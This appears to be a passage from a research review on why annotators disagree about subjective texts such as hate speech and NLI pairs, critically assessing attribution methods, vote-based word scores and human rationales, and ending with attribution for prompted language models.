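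A direct test of the inference would need many texts with dozens of votes each, and attribution methods that explain the same output, use the same reference and remove parts of the text by the same rule. It would measure whether conflict between the methods predicts the entropy of the votes better than text length and the model's own entropy do.

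## What have attributions shown on texts that divide annotators?

No published study seems to have run the test just described, so the existing evidence is less direct. Researchers have explained a few predictions on subjective texts, used attributions to help a second model predict disagreement, and scored words by how often annotators disagree about the texts that contain them.

### Two texts with low confidence

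In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato and colleagues explained predictions by two of their models. One detected abuse of chatbots and had learned from soft labels, while the other detected irony and had learned from majority labels. They chose models with high average confidence, about 98% in both cases, then selected the five test texts with the lowest confidence and published explanations for two:

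| | Abuse example | Irony example |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Majority label | Abusive | Not ironic |
| Soft label for the majority's choice | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Top words, layer integrated gradients | "fucker", "don't", "have" | "suburbs", "tiny", "fun", "gay" |
| Top words, LIME | "motherfucker" (0.63), "abuse" (0.15), "I" (0.09) | "fleece" (0.14), "shorts" (0.11), "gay" (0.09) |
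| Output shown in the SHAP plot | 0.036 | 0.044 |

Muscato and colleagues concluded that the inconsistencies between the methods highlight "the inherent subjectivity of target tasks" and match the variability of human judgments. The two examples don't support this conclusion.

The annotators all agreed that the abuse example was abusive. Only the model was unsure, so a conflict between explanations of this prediction can't reflect disagreement among people.

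The irony example is harder to interpret. Muscato and colleagues describe its soft label, 0.9 to 0.1, as slight disagreement, but the dataset has at most five annotators per text, and no vote among five or fewer people gives a share of 0.1. They seem to have applied the softmax function to the vote counts, raising e to the power of each count and dividing by the sum of the results. A three-to-one vote then becomes 0.88 and 0.12. An example in Muscato's thesis proposal, with three annotators and four possible stances, fits this reading. Its soft label is 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which is what softmax gives for a two-to-one vote.

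One in four annotators therefore probably found the text ironic. The soft label understates this disagreement, because a three-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.811 bits and the softmax version has only 0.527. Softmax also gives a unanimous vote by two people the same soft label as a three-to-one vote. Still, the vote was far from even, and the study had excluded all ties.

### Did the methods explain the same output?

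The layer integrated gradients and LIME results for the abuse example conflict less than they seem to. The model's tokenizer probably split "fucker" off from "motherfucker", so both methods ranked the same insult first but scored different units.

Muscato and colleagues also report that the methods "predict" different classes. On the abuse example, layer integrated gradients and LIME pointed to "abusive" and SHAP to "non-abusive". On the irony example, layer integrated gradients and SHAP pointed to "not ironic" and LIME to "ironic". But attribution methods only divide up an output of the model, and the model had already given each text one label.

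The SHAP plot for the abuse example suggests that the methods explained different numbers. SHAP explained an output of 0.036, while the model's confidence was 0.55. If 0.036 were the probability of "abusive", it would contradict the model. It could instead be a logit, but one logit isn't enough to tell which label the model chose. For example, logits of 0.036 for "abusive" and −0.165 for "non-abusive" would give "abusive" a probability of 0.55. The comparison therefore fails Sarpong and Commey's first check, that all methods explain the same output.

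LIME gave the insult a score of 0.63. If LIME was explaining the probability of 0.55, this score means that the probability would fall to about zero without the insult. The insult apparently raised the model's probability of abuse, but little else in the message did. This looks like a weakness of the model that people did not share.

The study also lacked a comparison with texts on which people agree and the model is confident. According to the thesis proposal, Muscato and colleagues examined the five most and five least confident predictions, but the proposal shows only the two low-confidence examples. The comparison is needed because Krishna and colleagues found strong conflicts between attribution methods even on ordinary news texts.

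Muscato and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They say the link between varying attributions and human subjectivity needs more study, warn against relying on a single method, and acknowledge that explanation methods often give less clear results for text than in other fields. They plan to include texts with high disagreement and to study the activity of individual neurons. Muscato also plans to investigate which parts of a text make a model uncertain and how that uncertainty relates to human disagreement, which would address the question much more directly.

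### Different explanations of confident predictions

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients on predictions that were mostly not borderline. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 news-site comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on 4,000 more. The model was right 94% of the time, but 92% of the test comments were non-toxic, and it missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones.

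They then explained selected correct predictions and errors, avoiding borderline cases. SHAP tended to concentrate the scores on a few explicit words, such as insults, while integrated gradients spread them over more of the text. In one comment that the model correctly classified as non-toxic with a probability of 0.997, integrated gradients gave the highest scores to "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165).

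If the two methods differ in this way even when the model is confident, the difference probably comes from how they work and isn't a sign that the model is uncertain. The evidence is weak because Dhara and Sheth describe a few chosen examples and don't measure how often the methods conflict. They also suggest that explanations can help moderators by exposing a model's uncertainty, but they don't measure it.

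Each comment in Civil Comments has a toxicity score based on the share of raters who found it toxic, and Dhara and Sheth labelled a comment toxic if its score was at least 0.5. A comment that 45% of raters found toxic therefore got the same label as one that no rater found toxic. One of the model's false alarms was a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton "looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". The original score would show whether raters were divided about it. Dhara and Sheth could have used the scores for all 118 false alarms to test whether the model's errors were concentrated on contested comments, and whether SHAP and integrated gradients conflicted more on those comments than on others.

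### Predicting disagreement from filtered text

Astorino, Rizzi and Fersini (2023), in *Integrated Gradients as Proxy of Disagreement in Hateful Content*, tested whether attributions can help to predict disagreement across whole datasets. They used four datasets from a competition on learning from disagreement, which Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) describe in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*:

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators per text | Texts with full agreement |
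|---|---|---|---|
| ArMIS: sexism in Arabic tweets | 943 | 3 | 65% |
| ConvAbuse: abuse of chatbots | 4,050 | 2–8 | 86% |
| MD-Agreement: offensive tweets | 10,753 | 5 | 42% |
| HS-Brexit: hate speech in tweets | 1,120 | 6 | 69% |

Astorino and colleagues reverse the figures for ArMIS and ConvAbuse, giving 86% and 65% respectively. Rizzi, Fontana and Fersini (2024) do the same in *Perspectives on Hate*, but their own counts of the test texts support Leonardelli and colleagues' figures. Annotators agreed fully on 92 of 145 ArMIS texts (63%) and 727 of 840 ConvAbuse texts (87%).

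The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, to detect hateful texts.
2. Use integrated gradients to score each token's contribution to the prediction.
3. Delete all tokens with scores below a threshold.
4. Run the shortened text through the hate model and take the model's internal representation of it.
5. Train a small second network to predict from this representation whether all annotators agreed. Some versions also give this network the hate model's predicted label or its probabilities.

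Astorino and colleagues reasoned that a text may be controversial if some of its words score high and others score low. But the filter keeps only tokens that score above the threshold, so it can remove the contrast they were looking for. If "idiot" scores +0.65 and "love you" scores −0.20, any threshold between these values reduces "love you, idiot" to "idiot". The second network then can't distinguish the affectionate message from an insult.

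These are the macro-F1 scores for predicting whether annotators agreed:

| | ArMIS | ConvAbuse | MD-Agreement | HS-Brexit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT trained directly on disagreement | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Filtered text | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Filtered text and predicted label | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Filtered text and probabilities | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The gains over mBERT were statistically significant on the first three datasets but not on HS-Brexit. At most half of each significant gain came with the filtered text (for example, 0.07 of the 0.16 on ArMIS), and the rest came from adding the hate model's predictions.

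Even the smaller gain can't be credited to the attributions, because the version with filtered text also adds a second network and training on hate labels to the baseline. Astorino and colleagues didn't run the two controls needed to isolate the filter's effect, which would give the same second network either the full text or a text with the same number of tokens removed at random.

The baseline also did about as well as guessing on the three datasets with significant gains. If a classifier ignores the text and guesses "agreement" at a fixed rate, its recalls (the share of each class that it finds) add up to about 1. The baseline's recalls added up to 0.92 on ArMIS and 1.02 on both ConvAbuse and MD-Agreement. It did much better on HS-Brexit, where its recalls added up to 1.42, compared with 1.45 for the best new version. The filtered text alone reached only 1.04 on ArMIS, which is still close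 to guessing.

Perhaps the most interesting result is that replacing the predicted label with the hate model's probabilities improved the score on all four datasets, by 0.01 to 0.04 (last two rows of the table). The probabilities show how confident the model is, so this fits the weak correlations other studies found between uncertainty and disagreement. But the improvements are small, and Astorino and colleagues did not test them separately for significance.

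### A similar result without attributions

In *Perspectives on Hate*, Rizzi and colleagues used the same four datasets and mBERT but no attributions, which makes their study the closest thing to a control. They fine-tuned mBERT to detect hate and to give texts with the same hate label similar internal representations. To predict disagreement about a new text, they found the most similar training texts, between 19 and 105 depending on the dataset, and checked how many had divided their annotators.

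The scores were 0.51 on ArMIS, 0.58 on ConvAbuse, 0.67 on MD-Agreement and 0.72 on HS-Brexit. They are better than those of the best version of the attribution method on two datasets and worse on the other two. The training and the final classifier differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, but it shows that a model can predict disagreement about equally well from the full text.

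Both studies also reduced the votes to a yes/no label for full agreement. In MD-Agreement, a four-to-one vote counts the same as a three-to-two vote, and each of these splits makes up almost 30% of the dataset. In ConvAbuse, the label also depends on how many people annotated the text, and no method could predict this part of the disagreement from the words. If 90% of readers would find a message harmless, two annotators would agree about it 82% of the time, but eight would agree only 43% of the time.

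Missing context also caused problems. Astorino and colleagues found that 70% of the misclassified HS-Brexit tweets referred to users or links that had been removed from the dataset. On MD-Agreement, they report an error rate of 42.8%, which is no better than the 42.3% that would result from labelling every tweet contested. However, the recalls in their results imply an error rate of about 39%.

### Scoring words by the annotators' votes

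A different approach is to calculate a word's score directly from the votes, without explaining a classifier. Rizzi, Astorino and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *Unraveling Disagreement Constituents in Hateful Speech*, and Rizzi and colleagues extended it to memes in *From Explanation to Detection*. The score of a word is

P(agreement | word) − P(disagreement | word)

where agreement means a unanimous vote. If annotators agreed fully on 13 of the 20 texts that contain a word, its score is 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30. A score of +1 means that they always agreed on texts with that word, and −1 means that they never did.

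A word's neutral score depends on how often annotators agree overall. In the meme dataset, they agreed fully on 65% of the memes, so a word unrelated to disagreement should score about +0.30, not 0. Memes containing a word that scores 0 are therefore contested more often than average.

Extreme scores can also arise by chance. The meme study excluded words that appeared fewer than ten times, but a word that appears in ten memes still has a 1.3% chance of a perfect +1.00 if it has nothing to do with agreement (0.65¹⁰). Among a thousand such words, about 13 would get this score. Words that scored +1.00 in the study included "flu", "folk", "bug" and "whale". The lowest-scoring words were "market" (−0.64), "fetish" (−0.60), "nut" (−0.57) and "hotel" (−0.50). Rizzi and colleagues plausibly connect "market" with memes about the "sexual marketplace", a phrase that people argue about, but "hotel"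 has no such obvious explanation.

To predict whether a whole text will divide people, the researchers take the sum, mean, median or minimum of its word scores and compare the result with a threshold. The prediction is easy to explain because it depends only on the word scores. However, it was not very accurate on memes. The best text-only version had a macro-F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.40 for a BERT baseline that labelled every meme as agreed.

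### Giving a word different scores in different contexts

A fixed score for each word can't distinguish "idiot" between friends from "idiot" between strangers. Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini (2025), in *Is a bunch of words enough to detect disagreement in hateful content?*, therefore calculate a new score each time a word appears:

1. Select the words that carry most of the content, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and hashtags.
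2. Use mBERT to represent each word in its context.
3. Find words in the training texts with similar representations.
4. Average the scores of these training words, giving more weight to the most similar ones.

Suppose "idiot" in our message resembles two uses in the training texts, one with a similarity of 0.9 and a score of −0.4, and the other with a similarity of 0.6 and a score of +0.2. The new score is (0.9 × −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) / 1.5 = −0.16, so "idiot" counts slightly towards disagreement.

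Rizzi and colleagues compared this method with four language models that they had fine-tuned to predict disagreement: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. The table adds the results of the other methods on the same datasets. Scores are again macro-F1:

| | ArMIS | ConvAbuse | MD-Agreement | HS-Brexit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients filter, with probabilities | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
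| Similar training texts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Fixed word scores, minimum | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Word scores in context, best combination | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Best of the four language models | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

No method is best overall. Rizzi and colleagues conclude that simple word scores are a promising alternative to language models because they need far less computing power. Their results mostly support this for the models they tested, but those models are small and old by late-2026 standards.

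The table also overstates the contextual scores, because it shows the best of four ways to combine them on each test set. Taking the minimum gave 0.65 on ConvAbuse but only 0.48 on ArMIS. Using the mean on every test set would have given 0.57, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.70. The figures for the language models have the same problem. On the smaller test sets (145 texts for ArMIS and 168 for HS-Brexit), differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

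The mBERT baseline in the 2025 paper is unreliable. Its three pairs of scores for ArMIS, MD-Agreement and HS-Brexit also appear in the earlier papers, but matched to different datasets. For example, 0.68 was the HS-Brexit score in 2023 and is the MD-Agreement score in 2025. As a result, mBERT seems to beat the word scores on MD-Agreement, although its score there was only 0.50 in the earlier papers.

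### What the highest-scoring words reveal

The most contested words in MD-Agreement were "Covid", "police", "coronavirus", "vote" and "President". Most of these are divisive topics, which is reasonable for a dataset about Covid-19, Black Lives Matter and the 2020 US election. The list for ConvAbuse was "compatriots", "throw", "flows", "reverse" and "Sanders", which is much harder to interpret. Rizzi and colleagues ranked words by the percentage of their uses with a negative score, which favours rare words because a word that appears once can easily reach 100%.

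Their best example of the effect of context is the word "Muslim" in two tweets from HS-Brexit. The method linked it to disagreement in "You can always go to those Muslim bastions of freedom" and to agreement in "As a Muslim, I welcome #Brexit". Annotators did disagree about the first tweet and agree about the second.

This shows that the score can change with context, but not that "Muslim" caused the disagreement. mBERT's representation of a word also contains information about the rest of the sentence, so the score for "Muslim" may partly reflect the sarcasm in "bastions of freedom". "Muslim" was also one of the search terms used to collect the tweets, which makes it common in both contested and uncontested texts.

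A word score also can't show who objects to a word. Three of the six HS-Brexit annotators were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and the other three formed a control group. Leonardelli and colleagues report that many tweets on which the two groups completely disagreed contained hashtags such as #illegals and #rapists. In every such case, the Muslim annotators saw hate speech and the control group did not. A score based on agreement could flag these hashtags as contested, but it wouldn't show that only the Muslim annotators saw hate speech, which is probably the most important fact about the disagreement.

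### Explaining a model that predicts disagreement

Attribution methods could also explain a model that has learned to predict annotator disagreement. This would avoid assuming that a hate classifier is uncertain about the same texts that divide people. Rizzi and colleagues suggest using integrated gradients this way but do not test it.

*Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) applied LIME to a model that predicted annotator disagreement from a text and its annotators' demographics. The explanations showed that the model used both. A separate simulation paired 600 texts from each of two datasets with 140 artificial annotators. For most texts, the predicted disagreement stayed roughly the same across annotators, which suggests that the model relied mainly on the text. The simulation shows how the model behaves but not how 140 real people would vote, because the artificial annotators were only demographic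 descriptions.

Another option is to train a language model to name possible causes of disagreement in words, as in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026). GPT-4o generated the training examples with access to the annotators' votes, and people then checked the examples.

An attribution for a disagreement model can only explain what that model has learned. Davani and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.47 on Gab posts, which corresponds to about 22% of the variation in disagreement. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of their model would therefore leave most of the variation unexplained.

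It would also remain unclear whether the highlighted words cause people to disagree or merely appear in texts that divide them. To test this, researchers could replace a high-scoring word, for example by changing "love you, idiot" to "love you, silly", and randomly assign new annotators to one version or the other. They would do the same with randomly chosen words. If replacing the high-scoring words reduced disagreement much more than replacing the random ones, the scores would have identified words that divide readers. Rizzi and colleagues considered human evaluation impractical because they could not bring back the original annotators, but this experiment would not need them.

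## Do the words annotators mark explain why they disagree?

Researchers can ask annotators which words led them to a label. The marked words form a human rationale, which helps test the idea that word scores can explain disagreement. If the words annotators mark don't account for their disagreement, scores from a model trained on their labels are unlikely to either.

If the marked words explain why annotators disagree, annotators should mostly mark the same words as those who chose the same label and different words from those who chose another. In "love you, idiot", for example, annotators who find the message offensive would mark "idiot" and the others would mark "love you".

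### Same words, different labels

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) presents labels, highlights and written reasons collected for 122 pairs of sentences. At least ten people judged whether the first sentence makes the second true, false or possibly either. Earlier annotators had disagreed about 110 of the pairs.

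The highlights had an average Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, of only 0.22. Among people who chose the same label, alpha was 0.25 to 0.31, so sharing a label barely made their highlights more similar. Two of the pairs show how far labels and highlights can come apart:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Labels | Alpha for highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are other reasons that wrecks cause fan excitement" | "A cause for fan excitement can be wrecks" | All "true" | 0.08 |
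| "What a brilliantly innocuous metaphor, devised by a master manipulator…" | "The simile was created by the manipulator" | 30% "true", 40% "either", 30% "false" | 0.43 |

For the second pair, three people highlighted exactly the words "metaphor" and "simile" but chose three different labels. One believed that all metaphors are similes, another that the manipulator might have created a simile as well, and the third that the two are different figures of speech. They agreed about which words mattered but disagreed about how the words are related, which highlights can't show.

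Part of the low agreement is noise. Annotators could highlight whole clauses by dragging the cursor, and they mentioned only 57% of the highlighted words in their written reasons.

A reader's threshold is also invisible in highlights. Suppose three people read "love you, idiot", mark every word, and judge how offensive it is on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Start | "idiot" | "love you" | Total | Threshold for "offensive" | Label |
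|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 0.10 | +0.65 | −0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Offensive |
| Second reader | 0.10 | +0.65 | −0.20 | 0.55 | 0.70 | Inoffensive |
| Third reader | 0.10 | +0.65 | −0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | Inoffensive |

The third reader gives more weight to the affection. Highlights wouldn't show this, but word scores with signs and sizes could. The second reader differs from the first only in the threshold, so even perfect word scores would be identical for the two. The same problem arises for a model trained on pooled votes, because its output depends on the mix of its annotators' thresholds, which isn't a property of any word.

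In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tested whether words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", which change what follows from a sentence, make annotators disagree more about sentence pairs. Across 3,113 pairs with 100 votes each, such features explained only a few percent of the variation in vote entropy. The pairs all came from items that had already divided annotators, which could weaken the relationship. People can also disagree strongly about pairs that contain none of these words. Given "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", 25 people thought it true that some offices are very unhelpful, 26 thought it false and 49 thought it could be either.

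### Marks also vary when everyone agrees

In *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), 332 people labelled the same ten film reviews as positive or negative and marked the words that supported their choice. They were unanimous on six reviews and nearly unanimous on the other four. But their agreement on which words to mark, measured by alpha, was only about 0.3, even among people with identical instructions. The typical participant marked about 12% of the words, so an alpha of 0.3 means that when one person marks a word, a second person also marks it roughly 38% of the time.

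Nearly everyone marked a few obvious words. Annotators differed most on indirect or ambiguous passages, negation and complex sentences. They also differed in how much they marked, from a few words to a third of the text.

The interface had a surprisingly large effect on how much people marked. When they had to click each word instead of dragging across several, the typical share of marked words fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. They tended to select full phrases like "worst movie I have seen" when dragging, but only "worst movie" when clicking. Asking for "words" instead of "words and phrases" raised alpha from 0.29 to 0.38. Other changes to the instructions made little difference. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) likewise reports that showing people examples doesn't help, but also that vague instructions make marks vary widely.

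Agreement on marks isn't always lower than agreement on labels. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, give figures for two hate speech datasets: the English-language HateXplain and HateBRXplain, with two experts per Portuguese Instagram comment about Brazilian politicians. Here they are next to the film reviews:

| | Alpha for labels | Alpha for marked words |
|---|---|---|
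| Film reviews | 0.8 to 1 | About 0.3 |
| HateBRXplain | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| HateXplain | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Annotators agreed most on labels and least on which words to mark in the film reviews. These reviews are much longer than most social media posts, so the comparison is rough. On HateXplain, annotators agreed slightly more about which words mattered than about the label. This could be because many of them noticed the same slur but disagreed about whether the post was hate speech or offensive language.

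Even when two camps mark different words, the task itself may be the cause, because annotators normally mark evidence only for the label they chose. If two readers both notice "idiot" and "love you" in a message, the one who labels it offensive will mark "idiot" and the one who labels it inoffensive will mark "love you". Their marks don't overlap, even though they saw the same evidence and only weighed it differently.

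Sullivan and colleagues also tried a version that avoids this problem by asking people to mark evidence for the opposite label too. The typical participant marked about 4% of the words as such evidence. If annotators who chose different labels for a contested text marked the same words as evidence for each label, we would know that they disagree about the weights or the threshold. The ten film reviews were too clear for this test, but the same design should work well on offensive language.

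### Do demographic groups mark different words?

Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited 744 annotators in six groups defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). The annotators labelled reviews as positive or negative or answered common-sense questions, and marked the words behind their choices. To keep differences in labels from affecting the result, the researchers compared marks only on the 522 items where all six groups gave the same label.

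Groups marked different words even on these items. On the reviews, younger Black annotators' marks were the least similar to those of other groups, while White annotators' marks were on average the most similar.

These differences may not all come from how the groups read. Each item had only one annotator from each group, so the data can't show whether two people from the same group mark more similar words than two people from different groups. On one set of film reviews, younger Black annotators also marked fewer words (25%, compared with 28% to 33% for the other groups), which could itself reduce the overlap. The comparison also left out every item on which the groups' labels differed, so it can't show whether annotators who choose different labels also mark different words.

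Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then used attention and a gradient-based method to find the words that most influenced the predictions of 16 language models. These words generally matched the marks of older or White annotators best. With the gradient-based method, the average agreement between models and people was 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. A model's plausibility score therefore depends partly on whose marks we compare it with. A model that predicted a group's labels well didn't necessarily match that group's marks.

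### Training models on graded marks

When several people mark words in a text, researchers usually keep only the words that most of them marked. This discards information, as a majority label does. Suppose all three annotators mark "idiot" and one also marks "love". The majority rationale is "idiot" alone, while a graded rationale gives "idiot" a weight of 1 and "love" a weight of 0.33.

Muscato and colleagues tested whether models do better with graded rationales and soft labels. They trained BERT models in two ways:

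- Masked rationale prediction first trains a model to fill in hidden parts of the human rationale, then trains it on the labels.
- Supervised rational attention does both at once. It minimises the error on the labels plus ten times the difference between the model's attention weights and the human marks.

The table shows how the results changed when soft labels and graded marks replaced the majority versions. When there were several graded models, it shows results for the one that ranked the marked words best.

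| | Divergence from votes (lower is better) | Ranking of marked words (higher is better) | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, attention | 0.180 → 0.120 | 0.753 → 0.798 | 0.442 → 0.386 | 0.283 → 0.334 |
| HateXplain, masking | 0.125 → 0.139 | 0.745 → 0.435 | 0.652 → 0.513 | 0.145 → 0.165 |
| HateBRXplain, attention | 0.061 → 0.048 | 0.831 → 0.814 | 0.430 → 0.427 | 0.108 → 0.120 |
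| HateBRXplain, masking | 0.056 → 0.066 | 0.607 → 0.578 | 0.123 → 0.459 | 0.284 → 0.085 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations generally do better on both kinds of measures, but these figures give that conclusion only limited support. The predictions moved closer to the annotators' votes with attention training but further away with masking. The ranking of marked words improved in one of four cases. The two faithfulness measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, got worse in three cases and much better in the fourth.

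The largest improvement in divergence, from 0.180 to 0.120, may have little to do with graded marks. When the researchers trained the attention model on majority labels with randomly sampled words as the rationale, its divergence was 0.131. Most of the improvement therefore required neither soft labels nor graded marks. On HateBRXplain, random words brought no improvement, so the gain there more likely came from the soft labels or the graded marks. The experiment doesn't show which, because it changed both together.

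All the models used a single fixed random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. The 0.180 could be an unlucky result. The single seed also limits a comparison of the words that two attention models selected, one trained on majority data and the other on soft data. Their overlap (shared words divided by all words either selected) was 0.42 in English and 0.51 in Portuguese, but two models trained on the same data with different seeds might overlap as little.

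Using attention as the explanation is a further weakness. Attention training rewards a model for attending to the words people marked, so a good match is partly a result of that training and doesn't show that the model used those words to choose the label. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to test integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP.

In one of Muscato and colleagues' examples, a model selected the words annotators had marked but favoured the label most of them had not chosen. Two annotators labelled a post about immigration as hate speech, and a third labelled it offensive. All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", but only the third marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". The soft model selected all nine words that any annotator had marked, which Muscato and colleagues see as evidence that it captures the diversity of rationales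 better. But it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, although only a third of the annotators had chosen that label. Its entropy of 0.881 bits is close to the annotators' 0.918, so comparing the marked words and the entropy would not reveal the mismatch in labels.

People also sometimes disagree about how good such explanations are. Five raters scored the soft model's explanations of 40 posts on a scale of 1 to 5. For a post with an explicit slur, four raters gave the explanation a 4 for plausibility and one gave it a 3. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the scores ranged from 1 to 4.

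### What written reasons add

The published version of the highlights study, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), drops the highlights and focuses on the written reasons. These show that people often disagree because they answer different questions about the same text. One statement said that the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether the following was large, while others accepted that it was and judged whether his stance was the reason. This kind of difference appeared in 28 of the 122 pairs.

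In 16 pairs, annotators gave the same label for clearly different reasons. For example, after a speaker complained of being sick of winter, two annotators judged "I'm so sick of summer" to be false. One pointed out that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. The other reasoned that someone who hates dead leaves in winter probably loves summer. Written reasons can also reveal mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues found six responses whose writers had misread the sentences.

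They also compared the causes of disagreement in the annotators' reasons with those that linguists had proposed from the sentences alone. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.30. This is a reason for caution about the causes that Sandri and colleagues assigned to offensive tweets, since their linguist also worked without the annotators' reasons.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted over 3,000 written reasons from two inference datasets into eight types, such as "absence of mention" and "inferential knowledge". In one case, two annotators judged the statement that an author's hunches were unrealistic. Both argued that the text didn't say, but one concluded that the statement could be true or false, and the other that it was false. They gave the same type of reason but applied different rules to missing information.

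For each pair of annotators, Hong and colleagues measured agreement on labels when the reasons were of the same type, and agreement on types when the labels were the same. Agreement on labels was higher, so they conclude that the type of reason predicts the label better than the reverse. The coding scheme probably explains part of this difference, since it has eight types but only three labels, and "absence of mention" mostly goes with "could be true or false".

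Different types of reasons do not fully account for disagreement either. In one of the datasets, pairs of annotators gave the same type of reason 62% of the time on items where all four annotators agreed on the label, and 54% of the time on items where the four used all three labels between them. In the other dataset, the difference was much larger, at 76% and 50%.

The same person can also keep a label and change the reason. *In the Eye of the Beholder* had the same people judge each statement twice, first against a caption and then against the photograph the caption described. Across 850 pairs of written reasons, people kept the label and gave a similar reason in 234, and kept the label but gave a different reason in 157, a change that the votes alone would not show.

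Annotators write reasons to justify their choices, and the reasons they give may not be what led them to those choices. But in writing they can state a relation, an assumption or a rule, which makes written reasons much more useful than highlights for understanding disagreement.

### Personal styles of explanation

Annotators give different reasons partly out of habit. Hong and colleagues found that one annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others, working on largely the same items, did so in 20% and 16%.

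In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such habits are stable enough to identify a person. They used an inference dataset in which the same four people had labelled and explained 500 items. A language model converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers, and the researchers removed the part that resembled the item. They then trained a classifier to identify the annotator from what was left, and tested it on new items. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

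The classifier was right 57% of the time when given a single explanation and 96% of the time when given the average of 50 explanations by the same person. Averaging helps because the subject matter changes from item to item while the person's habits stay the same.

The classifier could have recognised annotators without detecting a distinctive way of reasoning. The annotators also differed in the length of their explanations and in how often they used words like "might" or wrote in the first person. The classifier had access to their labels too, and some annotators preferred certain labels. The result shows that people have stable habits, but not that these habits cause their disagreements.

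Chen and colleagues also trained language models to imitate each annotator. The most successful method taught a model to prefer the target annotator's answer over another annotator's answer to the same item. For the inference dataset, they mainly paired answers with the same label, so the model had to learn from the explanations. Models trained this way imitated the annotators better than a model prompted with 50 of a person's past answers.

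Highlights of offensive text might reflect personal style less than the written explanations of sentence pairs used in these experiments. But people differ greatly in how much they mark, which suggests that habits matter in highlighting too. If one annotator marks "idiot" and another marks the whole message, we would need to see how both mark other messages before attributing the difference to this message.

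## How far do post-hoc explanations make a large language model transparent?

Large language models can write reasons for their labels, as the annotators in the last section did. Researchers can also score the words in a model's input, as they do for fine-tuned classifiers. Both kinds of explanation are harder to interpret when the model works from a prompt, because it reads instructions along with the text and may write several paragraphs before it gives a label.

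### Choosing what to explain

A fine-tuned classifier has one probability for each label. A prompted model offers at least three outputs that word scores could explain:

- The probability of the label's first token. This is closest to a classifier's output, but it requires a model that answers with the label straight away.
- The probability of the whole answer. If the answer is a full sentence, a word can get a high score because it changes the phrasing, even if the label stays the same.
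- A stated confidence, such as "0.6". The scores then explain what the model reports about its uncertainty, which can differ from its token probabilities.

The prompt for "love you, idiot" might also include a definition of offensive language and two labelled examples, and an attribution method will score their words too. We could treat the instructions as fixed and score only the message. The scores would then be measured against a prompt with an empty message, but a chat model may reply to that prompt that there is nothing to label, so its label probabilities there mean very little.

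Written reasoning also complicates measuring a word's effect. Suppose a model reasons that "idiot" is an insult and concludes that the message is offensive. The probability of "offensive" may then be 0.99. If we delete "idiot" from the message but keep the reasoning, the probability will probably hardly change, so the word's score is about 0. If we instead let the model reason afresh about "love you", it might call the message offensive in only 5% of attempts, compared with 55% for the full message, so "idiot" scores +0.50. The second method measures the word's full effect, including its effect on the reasoning, but it needs many attempts for each edit.

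Users of a closed model can't calculate its gradients, so they can't use integrated gradients or layer conductance. They can still delete one word at a time, query the model repeatedly, and count how often it gives each answer. For a 20-word text with 100 answers per version, this leave-one-out method takes 2,100 queries, and each word's score still has a standard error of about 0.07 when the probabilities are near 0.5.

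### A probabilistic score for prompts

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose a score that needs neither gradients nor deletion:

score of a token = ln [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over every token in the model's vocabulary that could fill the gap, weighted by each replacement's probability given the rest of the prompt. Language models only predict forwards, so they don't provide these weights directly. Shilpika and colleagues calculate them with Bayes' rule, multiplying the replacement's probability after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens once the replacement is in place.

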